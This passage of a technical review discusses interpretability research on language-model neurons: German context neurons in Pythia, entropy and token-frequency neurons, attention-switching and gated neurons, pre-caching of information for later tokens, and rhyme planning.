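L3N669 was one of 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's MLP neurons, that reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 for German at some point in training. Quirke and colleagues tested each probe on 4,000 activations, so the sampling error in a score near 0.85 is only about 0.006. That is too small for luck to explain scores this high, even though the team picked each neuron's best checkpoint.

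Most of these neurons became accurate around checkpoint 10 and lost much of their accuracy by checkpoint 15, about 4,500 steps later. Some may never have represented German specifically. The test compared German only with English, so a neuron that responded to strings of word fragments in any language could also have scored well.

Ablating most of these neurons individually had no noticeable effect on the loss, but this is only weak evidence that the short-lived ones had no use. Quirke's team measured the effects at every tenth checkpoint, so probably only the measurement at checkpoint 10 falls within the brief period when most of these neurons were accurate. The neurons may also have duplicated one another. If ablating all 229 together would have raised the loss by 10%, and each contributed equally, ablating one would have raised it by about 0.04%. A better test would be to ablate them together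 at checkpoints 10 and 11.

Quirke and colleagues compare these neurons with class-selective neurons in image models, which respond mainly to one category of picture. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied ResNet-50, an image classifier, as it trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

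(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest its average for the other classes. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images (the first epoch) and mostly fell back over the next few. It stayed high in the last layers, which have to separate the classes.

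In most of the early and middle layers, ablating the selective neurons harmed the network more early in training than later. Ranadive's team also added a term to the training loss that penalised selectivity in these layers. The network became markedly less accurate if they applied the penalty from the start, but was about as accurate as usual if they introduced it after one to five epochs. They conclude that the selective neurons help the network early in training and are later left over from that stage.

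There are reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. Even in the first epochs, ablating random neurons in these layers did more damage than ablating selective ones. Extra pressure to increase selectivity early in training did not help, and Ranadive's team say it was harmful. The network may simply be sensitive to any strong disturbance during the first epoch. When they removed the penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs.

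The German neurons followed a similar path of early growth and decline, but Quirke's team did not find the early importance that Ranadive and colleagues reported. The tasks also differ, because German is a property of the input text, not an answer the model has to give. Penalising German detectors during Pythia's first thousand steps, then training the model normally, could show whether they helped L3N669 or the trigrams develop.

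The detectors may have disappeared because training repurposed their neurons. In a multilingual model, neurons tied to one language might also merge into neurons shared between languages. *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) found that in BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, the neurons encoding linguistic features overlapped more between languages as training went on, though with severe drops along the way. Pythia had little German text to learn from, so such merging is at best a partial explanation.

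Early neurons need not be unstable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed neurons that recur in separately trained models and found that most persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000, with more turnover in the middle layers. Those measurements began long after Pythia's German detectors had disappeared, so the two findings do not conflict.

### How learning-rate warm-up complicates the timeline

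Checkpoint 10 falls within the warm-up, the first 1,430 steps of Pythia's training, when the learning rate rose linearly from zero to its full value. The learning rate determines how far each step moves the weights. Warm-up is standard practice because, as *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) explains, it guides the model towards regions where large steps do not make training unstable. Quirke and colleagues say the warm-up may partly explain why the model acquired so many abilities around the same time.

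The size of the effect is easy to estimate. At step t of the warm-up, the learning rate is t/1,430 of its full value. The first 512 steps therefore add up to

(1 + 2 + … + 512) / 1,430 ≈ 92

steps at the full rate. The next 488 steps add up to 258, nearly three times as many as all the steps before them. Abilities that would otherwise have appeared at different times could therefore appear close together.

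Suppose one trigram needs ten times as much training as another, and progress depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. At a constant learning rate, if the model learned the easier trigram at step 500, it would learn the harder one at step 5,000, or checkpoint 15. During Pythia's warm-up, the sum grows with the square of the number of steps, so the model would learn the harder trigram at about step 1,600, only one or two checkpoints after the easier one.

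Pythia has only one checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, which adds to the problem. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes BERT, a model that fills in missing words, improving on n-grams of every length at the same time, but notes that infrequent checkpoints may have made the changes look simultaneous.

A fall in the loss may also date the wrong event. If h is the final residual stream and w is a token's vector in the unembedding matrix, the token's logit changes between two checkpoints by

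Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The loss can therefore fall because the residual stream contains better information or because the unembedding matrix has learned to use it. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in larger Pythia models. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B at step 1,000 favoured the incorrect "is" over "are". When they applied the unembedding matrix from the end of training to the same residual stream, the model favoured "are".

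He and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600 in all three Pythia models they studied, around the time Pythia 70M learned the trigrams. They also trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of this matrix. With a higher rate, the matrix developed earlier, and the gap between what the residual stream encoded and what the model predicted closed sooner. The rate had little effect on the final loss. When an ability appears in a model's predictions therefore depends partly on this learning rate.

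The same problem could have affected the trigrams, with the later layers recognising German phrases before the logits reflected it. The F1 scores of the German neurons do not have this problem, because the probes use the activations directly. Warm-up also cannot explain why the trigrams came to depend on L3N669, since this happened more than 18,000 steps after warm-up ended.

### Are abilities learned in sudden steps?

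Quirke's team set their results against the quantization model of Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. It aims to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow or train for longer, even though particular abilities can appear abruptly. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate skills, called quanta, each of which a model has either learned or not. Models learn the most useful skills first, and the share of predictions that use the k-th skill follows a power law:

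p_k ∝ k^−(α + 1)

If each skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that use it, a model with the first n skills has an excess loss proportional to the total share of the skills it lacks:

Σ_{k>n} p_k ∝ n^−α

Many sudden gains thus add up to a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 from how loss fell with model size across six Pythia models. With that value, doubling the number of skills removes only about 6% of the remaining excess loss.

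Michaud's team demonstrated the mechanism on 500 artificial tasks with different frequencies. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, at a time that depended largely on how common the task was, while the average loss declined smoothly. In Pythia, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. They suggest that such tokens depend on several skills.

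If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, as Michaud and colleagues suggest for training on fresh data, a trigram ten times as common as another should take a tenth as long to learn. But Quirke and colleagues found that the model learned almost all 189 German trigrams around checkpoint 10. The trigrams may have had similar frequencies, or warm-up may have reduced the differences in learning time. The trigrams may also have all depended on one earlier skill, such as moving information from the previous token. Suddenly acquiring that skill would have made many trigrams learnable at once, and their own frequencies would have mattered less.

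The gate formed gradually and brought no visible gain on the phrases it controls, which poses a different problem for the quantization model. The model describes skills that lower the loss, so it makes no clear prediction about changes that don't affect the loss. Quirke and colleagues suggest that circuits that reorganise existing mechanisms may develop differently from those that add new abilities, but they do not claim to have refuted the model.

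A supporter of the model could also reply that the gate formed in many small, sudden steps. Each trigram might have come to depend on L3N669 abruptly, at its own time, and the average over all of them would still have risen smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) give some support to this kind of reply. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, they divided changes in the loss by the directions in which the weights moved and grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways. They found sudden improvements, in both arithmetic and English text, that the average loss had hidden.

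A gradual curve could consist of many jumps too small to see, so the claim that this one does needs a test. Quirke's team measured the direct and indirect effects at every fifth checkpoint, or every 5,000 training steps for most of training. Repeating the ablation at every saved checkpoint, separately for each trigram, would show whether most of a trigram's dependence on the neuron developed within a thousand training steps or over tens of thousands. If the dependence grew slowly even for individual trigrams, it might still have grown in smaller jumps, for example as later neurons began to use the German signal one after another.

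Internal changes can also come before a sudden gain in performance. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models trained on algorithmic problems gradually developed "quiet" features, which did not improve performance until the models suddenly mastered the whole task. The German gate does not appear to have prepared for such a gain on the trigrams, since their loss improved only marginally through the end of training. The trigram measurements would have missed a gain on other kinds of text.

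## Neurons that adjust confidence and attention

All known effects of the German neuron favour particular tokens. It raises the logits of common German words and enables later layers to complete German phrases. Some other neurons make the whole distribution over next tokens flatter or sharper, and others switch attention heads off. Nobody has shown that a context neuron does either, but the experiments on these other neurons suggest what else a context neuron could do and how to test for it.

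### A large neuron with almost no effect on the logits

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They first looked for neurons that responded to the same text in every copy. In one GPT-2 Medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed their threshold, including a neuron for medical text and many that were active on any non-English text. They then looked for neurons with unusual output weights, regardless of what text activated them, and found the entropy neurons.

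Training with weight decay penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. Neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer, has the 15th largest weights in the model. Yet its direct effect varies less across tokens than that of any other neuron. An effect this even barely changes the probabilities, and there are no later layers for the neuron to influence, so it seemed to have no function.

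To find out what it did, Gurnee's team fixed its activation at larger and larger values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. The entropy of the next-token distribution rose sharply. Entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

summed over all tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The rank of the correct token hardly changed, so the model became less confident without changing its mind about which tokens were likely. A neuron in the layer before, L22.2882, writes in almost the opposite direction (the cosine between their output weights is −0.886) and lowers the entropy.

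The result may not carry over to ordinary text, and Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases in which raising the activation lowered the entropy.

### How normalisation shrinks every logit

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explained the effect by the normalisation before the unembedding matrix. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, and an entropy neuron exploits it as follows:

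1. The neuron adds a large vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix barely reads, so the logits hardly change directly.
2. The residual stream becomes longer.
3. The normalisation divides the whole vector by a larger number.
4. The part that the unembedding matrix does read shrinks, and all the logits shrink with it.

Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3. The new length is √(100 + 300) = 20, so the normalisation divides by twice as much, which halves every logit.

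| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.51 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02. The loss rises from 0.41 to 0.68 if A comes next, but falls from 2.41 to 1.68 if C does. The neuron therefore helps when the model would otherwise be too confident.

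It is odd that such unread directions exist, because GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits and could easily use every dimension. Stolfo's team ranked the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the matrix reads them and found that the strength drops to nearly zero for about the last dozen. The entropy neurons wrote almost exclusively to these directions.

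To test the explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed single neurons at their average activation on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the normalisation free to adjust and once with its divisor frozen at the original value. For 100 random neurons, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect that fixing the neuron had on the loss, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found similar neurons in six other models, including Pythia 410M and LLaMA2 7B.

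Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the same mechanism by replacing every normalisation in GPT-2 with division by a constant, retraining the model briefly as they went. Ablating the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium then had no effect on the loss. Retraining with the normalisation left in weakened these neurons but did not eliminate their effect. The model without normalisation also became overconfident, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53, though Baroni's team suspect that losing the neurons' effect explains only part of the change.

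They also found that direct logit attribution was off by about half the average size of the true direct effect for attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, because the method treats the normalisation divisor as fixed. A context neuron that seems to have no effect by this method could therefore still affect the predictions by changing the divisor.

### What activates entropy neurons

Neuron 2,378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented large losses when it was confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues call this hedging. In one web text, the neuron was active after the fragment "Mes", where the model wrongly expected "otherapy".

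The neuron also responded to repetition. Stolfo's team took 100 tokens of web text and repeated them, which makes the second copy easy to predict. When they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-copy average, the entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%. Induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, raise the neuron's activation. When Stolfo's team forced three of these heads to attend only to the first token of the text, the activation fell almost to its level in the first copy.

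This also happens outside artificial repetitions. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions from a supplied document. Ablating five induction heads lowered the activation of the entropy neurons in all three models they tested this way. Ablating 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer barely changed it.

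An entropy neuron that only rescales the logits cannot change which token is most likely, but real ones evidently do a little more. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is" and always took the most likely next token. When they ablated 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's knowledge switched to the prompt's claim, compared with 0.3% when they ablated random neurons. Of the answers that had matched the model's knowledge, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. So entropy neurons seem to hold back copying, but the evidence that they settle conflicts between the prompt and the model's knowledge is weak.

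Large weights may not reliably identify entropy neurons in newer models. In Llama-3-8B, Tighidet's team found neurons that wrote to the unread directions but had smaller weights than most neurons.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) looked at whether entropy neurons explain why a model's confidence changes when developers train it further to act as an assistant. It found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after this training, and concluded that they cannot explain the change. But it based this on a comparison of weights, and the same neurons could still be more active after the training.

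### Token-frequency neurons

A model that has little idea what comes next can fall back on how common each token is overall. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the predictions towards or away from these frequencies. For a token with frequency f_i in the training data, they defined

v_i = log f_i − (average of log f over all tokens)

A neuron that adds c·v_i to the logit of each token i multiplies the odds of one token against another by the ratio of their frequencies, raised to the power c. To find such neurons in Pythia 410M, Stolfo's team ablated one neuron at a time and then restored the logits' original component along v, the frequency direction. If this reversed much of the ablation's effect, the neuron worked largely through that direction.

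One of the clearest examples, neuron 417 in layer 23, makes the model's predictions less confident and closer to overall token frequencies. Surprisingly, it does so by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that without this neuron, the model predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

Token-frequency neurons differ from a neuron that favours common German words because their effect depends on how often each token appears in the entire training set. If " the" made up 3% of all tokens and " und" 0.02%, their log frequencies would differ by ln 150, or about 5.0. With c = 0.2, a token-frequency neuron would raise " the" relative to " und" by 1.0, even in German text, whereas a German neuron raises " und" relative to " the".

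Later work treats the frequency direction, rather than any neuron, as the basic unit. According to *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), models encode overall token frequencies as a direction in the final residual stream that is spread over many coordinates, none of which dominates. Frequency neurons write to this direction.

*Distributed Specialization* (2025) searches for "rare-token neurons" by ablating neurons and measuring the loss on infrequent tokens. This test could also pick out a context neuron. German tokens are rare in the Pile, so ablating a German neuron might raise the loss on rare tokens even if the neuron has nothing to do with frequency in general.

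A German neuron could still help when a model is unsure of the next token, since guessing by overall frequency would produce mostly English words in the middle of a German text. A useful check would be whether the neuron's activation rises at tokens where the model is unsure. If it is equally active at all German tokens, it only adds a fixed preference for German, which matters more when the rest of the model doesn't strongly favor any token.

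### Neurons that switch attention heads off

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so a head cannot simply attend to nothing. Many heads instead direct most of their attention to the first token of the sequence when they have nothing to contribute. In GPT-2 Medium, the median head's output vector for this token is 19.4 times shorter than its average for other tokens. If such a head places 95% of its attention there, its output has at most about

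0.05 + 0.95 / 19.4 ≈ 0.10

of that average length.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suspected that some neurons control this switch. Let W_Q be the matrix that turns the residual stream into a head's query, and let k_first be the first token's key. For each pair of neuron and head, they computed

h = (W_Q · w_out) · k_first

with w_out scaled to length one. A positive h means that activating the neuron should draw the head's attention to the first token and so weaken the head's output.

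Gurnee and colleagues tested neuron 3,594 in layer 4, which had the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5. They removed the neuron's contribution from the input of this head only, and only at the current token. The head then paid less attention to the first token and its output grew, so the neuron had been reducing it. The test shows how the neuron affects the head, but not how that effect changes the model's predictions. Gurnee and colleagues give five more examples of neurons that reduce or increase a head's output.

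A head can also switch off without any neuron controlling it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. No MLP layer comes before this head, so the tokens must determine when it is active. Other neurons help make the first token the place where heads attend by default. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a few "sink neurons" that give the first token an unusually long vector, which is associated with the high attention it receives.

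### Gated neurons in newer models

Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. Leaving out biases, such a neuron adds

w_out · act(w_gate · r) · (w_in · r)

to the residual stream. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified the neurons of 12 models by comparing the directions they read with the direction they write. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write roughly along a direction they also read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half do. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, whose w_in and w_out point in similar directions while w_gate points elsewhere. They strengthen a signal that is already present, but only under a condition.

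The condition could be a context. Suppose w_gate detects German text and w_in detects evidence for a phrase. Without a German signal, the gate and the output are both zero, however strong the phrase evidence is. Pythia's neurons can only add the two signals, so strong phrase evidence can produce some output even without the German signal. Gerstner and Schütze did not look for a neuron that detects German in this way, but judging by their count, neurons of the same general form seem to be common.

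The models' last layers contain more depletion neurons, which weaken a direction they detect. One neuron in OLMo-7B, for example, reduces evidence for and against the word "again". A depletion neuron can lower the model's confidence in one candidate without flattening the whole distribution. An entropy neuron would probably be classed as orthogonal output instead, if it doesn't itself detect the unread directions it writes to. The orthogonal output category contains most neurons and covers many functions.

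The classification uses only weights, and Gerstner and Schütze have yet to test it with ablations. Its results also differ from findings in older models. In GPT-2, neurons that weaken their own input direction occur mostly in early layers, so the roles known from GPT-2 may be distributed differently in gated models.

### Could a context neuron do the same?

A context neuron that adjusts confidence would be useful because some kinds of text are more predictable than others. A small model that has seen little German, for example, might do better if it made less confident predictions on German text. Quirke and colleagues' loss figures for the German neuron cannot show whether it does this, because loss rises both when the model loses information about the right tokens and when its confidence is too high or too low.

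The repetition experiment comes closest to showing an entropy neuron that is also a context neuron. Repetition of an earlier passage is a property of many tokens in a row, and neuron 2,378 in GPT-2 Small tends to be more active throughout the second copy. However, it is also active at isolated points such as "Mes", and nobody has shown with a probe that its activation separates repeated text from other text, so it does not yet qualify as a context neuron.

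For the German neuron, a change in entropy after ablation would not be enough, since any neuron that raises the logits of German words changes the entropy too. One would measure the entropy on German text in three runs:

| Run | German neuron | Later layers | Final divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | At its English average | Outputs from run 1 | Recalculated |
| 3 | At its English average | Outputs from run 1 | Frozen at its value in run 1 |

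If the entropy changed by 0.20 in the second run but only by 0.05 in the third, most of the change would come from the normalisation. The gap between the logits of two English words provides another check, because rescaling would multiply it by the same factor as every other gap, while a push towards German words would leave it unchanged. Random neurons with equally large outputs should serve as a control, because removing any large vector changes the divisor.

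These runs would miss a confidence effect that passes through later layers. The German neuron is in a middle layer of Pythia 70M and could activate an entropy neuron in the last layer. A test for this would let the later layers respond to the ablation and record how the entropy neurons' activations change. Pythia 410M and 1B would be good models to start with, since Stolfo's team has already found entropy neurons in them.

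To measure a neuron's effect on attention, one would compare each later head's attention weights on the same text before and after ablating the neuron. If the weight on the first token falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and all the other weights double, the neuron was reducing the head's effect. If the other weights change by different factors, the neuron was also influencing which of the other tokens the head attends to.

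A context neuron is active on most tokens of a text, so it can change the keys of earlier tokens as well as the current query. If it raises the attention scores of all German tokens equally, the proportions among them stay the same, but they gain attention at the expense of the first token and any English words. Deleting the neuron's contribution only at the current token, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would miss this shift. One would have to repeat the deletion at the earlier tokens, preferably in a text that mixes German and English.

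## Whether context is computed for later tokens

A context neuron's activation at one position might also help with the predictions the model makes at later positions. This is the strictest sense in which a neuron could have a function beyond the next token. The usual training objective allows it, and experiments show that language models compute some things in advance and that larger models do this more. Nobody seems to have tested whether context neurons play a part in this.

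### How later losses shape an earlier activation

Let a_t be a neuron's activation at position t, and let L_s be the loss on the prediction made at position s. Attention in these models only looks backwards, so a_t can affect the losses at position t and later but none before it. If L is the sum of all the losses, then

dL/da_t = ∂L_t/∂a_t + Σ_{s>t} ∂L_s/∂a_t

The first term is the effect on the neuron's own position, both directly and through later layers. The second is the sum of the effects on all later positions, which can only arise through attention in later layers. To update each of the neuron's input weights, training multiplies the sum of the two terms by the weight's effect on a_t, then adds up the results over all positions.

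Suppose slightly raising the activation increases the loss at its own position at a rate of 0.02 but lowers the loss at each of 100 later positions at a rate of 0.001. The total rate is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08, so training strengthens the activation even though doing so worsens the immediate prediction.

The second term is always zero for neurons in the last layer, because no attention follows them. Entropy neuron 2,378 in GPT-2 Small is in the last layer, so it cannot affect the computation at later tokens. The model's Commonwealth English neuron is in the first layer and has 11 attention layers after it. The German neuron in Pythia 70M has two attention layers after it.

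Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, split the gradient into the part from each position's own loss and the part from later losses, and measured both at saved checkpoints of Pythia 410M. The first part was consistently larger, so the immediate prediction dominated training.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Information at one position can help at a later one for two reasons. The model may compute something for later use that is irrelevant to the current prediction, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. Or the features that best serve the current prediction may also happen to help later ones, which they call breadcrumbs.

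Wu's team devised myopic training to separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs. The model attends to earlier positions as usual, but the gradient from a later position's loss doesn't flow back into them. The loss at position 200 can still train the model to read what is stored at position 40, but not to change what it stores there. A myopic model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching. The myopia gap, the difference between its loss and an ordinary model's, measures how much pre-caching helps.

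They first checked the method on an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. At each position the model receives a random number x. It must output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers with probability p, and otherwise repeat the current number. The efficient strategy is to compute sin(10x) as soon as x arrives, although this never helps at that position. With p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that no later answer will need a given sine. Even so, the ordinary two-layer model reached a scaled loss of 0.096, while the myopic one reached 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes also recovered the current sine from the ordinary model's first layer.

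Ordinary text gave a different picture. Wu's team trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 Small from scratch on passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94% of the benefit. The remaining 0.12 is small but real. The myopic model did better at the start of a text, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next token, but did worse after that.

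In another test, they trained a new model only to make the current prediction, using information about earlier positions from the frozen ordinary model. The new model's loss was 3.26. Preparing for later predictions therefore seems to raise the ordinary model's loss on current ones by only about 0.02.

Wu and colleagues then gave Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters further training, either ordinary or myopic. From the 70M model upwards, the gap grew with size, and they consider it no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. The trend is suggestive, but the models had already had ordinary training, so any pre-cached features could have survived the myopic phase and made the gap too small. The sudden change of objective could also have disrupted the larger models more and exaggerated the trend. Because the passages had only 64 tokens, the experiment could not test whether computation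 at one token helps with another 160 positions away.

Multiplication shows that the type of task matters as well as the size of the model. An ordinary GPT-2 multiplied numbers of up to five digits more accurately when Wu's team padded the numbers with extra zeros, which gave the model more positions to compute at. The same padding cut the myopic model's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers from 39% to 5%.

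The language of a text is an almost perfect breadcrumb, meaning a feature computed to predict the next token that also helps predict later ones. It is useful for next-token prediction at nearly every position, and it rarely changes within a text. A neuron that detects German could therefore form without any training signal from the losses at later positions and still be useful there. Whether later positions use the neuron's earlier activations is a separate question from whether training shaped it for that purpose.

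### Why a good predictor may keep more than the next token needs

Sometimes the language of a text doesn't affect the next token but does affect one soon afterwards. For example, a model might predict lists that alternate numbers with animal names, where half the lists are in German and half in English. If a list begins "1 Tiger", and "Tiger" is three times as common in the German lists as in the English ones, the probability that the list is German is 0.75. The next token is "2" in either language, so this evidence doesn't help predict it. But if "Hund" (dog) makes up 10% of the names in German lists, its probability after the "2" is 0.075, whereas a model that didn't retain the evidence would give it 0.05. Assuming that the other names differ between the languages, retaining the evidence lowers the average loss on the second name by 0.13 nats.

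The hidden language has two states here, but the whole process has more, because it also matters whether a number or a name comes next, and which number. Two hidden states in total would not be enough for this effect, because the next-token probabilities would then either differ whenever the beliefs differed or never change.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers keep such distinctions. They generated training data from hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states at random and emit a token with each move. An ideal observer who knows the process holds a belief state η, a list of the probabilities of each hidden state given the tokens so far. After token x, the observer updates it to

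η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)·1)

where T^(x) contains the probability of emitting x and moving from each state to each other state. Multiplying by 1, a vector of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Their simplest illustration is a process with three hidden states that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. Consider an observer who joins at an unknown point:

| Tokens seen | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
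|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 1, 0 | 50% | 75% |

After "0, 1", the next token is a random bit and the one after it is a 0. After "1, 0", the observer cannot tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the fixed 0. The two belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the token after it.

In their main test of this point, Shai's team used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has five hidden states and leads to 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. They trained a four-layer transformer on this data and fitted a linear map from its residual stream to the correct belief state for each input. The distances between belief states in the transformer matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token predictions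 much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token.

No single layer contained all of these distinctions, so Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of every layer to recover them. The last layer before the unembedding represented the belief states poorly. This makes sense, since information that isn't needed to predict the next token can disappear by then. In another process, where different beliefs do lead to different next-token predictions, the belief states were still readable in the last layer.

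The experiment shows that the information was present, but Shai's team did not change it to see whether later predictions depended on it. The networks were also tiny, with vocabularies of two or three tokens and a context of ten. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so good prediction does not require that format.

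The theory applies most directly to recurrent networks, which have to carry everything they will use later in their hidden state. A recurrent network processing the list would have to keep the evidence for German in that state while predicting "2". A transformer can attend directly to "Tiger" when predicting the next animal. It still has to store the evidence somewhere, but not necessarily at the position of the "2".

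Shai and colleagues suggest that different users in the training data act like separate processes, which a model has to tell apart using the context. Languages would be similar, and a German neuron could represent part of the model's belief about which process is generating the text. Another study of small transformers, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), found that attention to past tokens decays with distance, so older evidence counts for less. The six context heads in GPT-2 Small weight their evidence similarly.

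### Planning for a rhyme

Rhyme is a good test of preparation for later tokens, because the first line of a couplet constrains a word that may be eight or more tokens away. In the best-known experiment, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts how it worked. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey's team used an auxiliary network to break the model's activity down into more interpretable features, and found features for "rabbit" at the line break, before the second line had begun.

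When they suppressed these features, the model produced lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it. When they inserted a feature for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. This is causal evidence that activity at one position influenced much later tokens. However, the model is closed, so outside researchers could not repeat the experiment on it.

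Three studies from 2026 looked for the same behaviour in open models. Two of them distinguish forward planning, in which an early representation influences a later word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words in between to fit the later word.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", they computed the average difference in activations between first lines with the two endings. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. In nearly all of the models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To test for backward planning, where the intended rhyme affects the words before it, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in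 the missing word. The model still chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already favored that rhyme. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, even at 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, are more sceptical. In Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, they also changed the rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line, succeeding about 40% of the time in the larger models. But a model given the new line to finish was no more likely to reach the new rhyme than when given the original line. They interpret these results as evidence of forward planning but little backward planning.

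A difference between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Maar's team removed the first line, so only the second could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and measured the new rhyme while still steering the model towards it. A strong signal from the first line could have masked a weaker one from the words of the second.

Maar's team could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Changing the last word's representation may simply make the model attend to a different rhyme word later, much as editing the prompt would. This would not require the model to have prepared anything for the rhyme in advance.

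Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this more directly by replacing a model's activations on a couplet, at one position and layer, with those from a couplet with another rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing early-layer activations at the last word of the first line made the model produce the other rhyme, but this stopped working around layer 30. From that layer, replacing activations at the line break worked instead, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme 63% of the time (95% interval 48% to 78%). Five attention heads carried most of the rhyme information from the word to the line break.

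In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect in any layer, although a probe could decode the rhyme from them. These models continued to use information from the rhyme word itself. Information about a later token can therefore be present at a position without the model using it, even in a larger model. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than overall token frequencies did.

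Such results suggest that planning depends on what a task demands. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between models trained on an artificial grammar, which encoded information mainly about the next few tokens, and models trained to find paths, which encoded a comparatively large amount about tokens further ahead.

A representation of a later word can help a model predict the next token rather than later ones. Hanna and Ameisen also gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model represented "accountant" before it wrote the article, and suppressing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. The later word determined the next token, so its representation could be what Wu and colleagues call a breadcrumb, even though it concerns the future.

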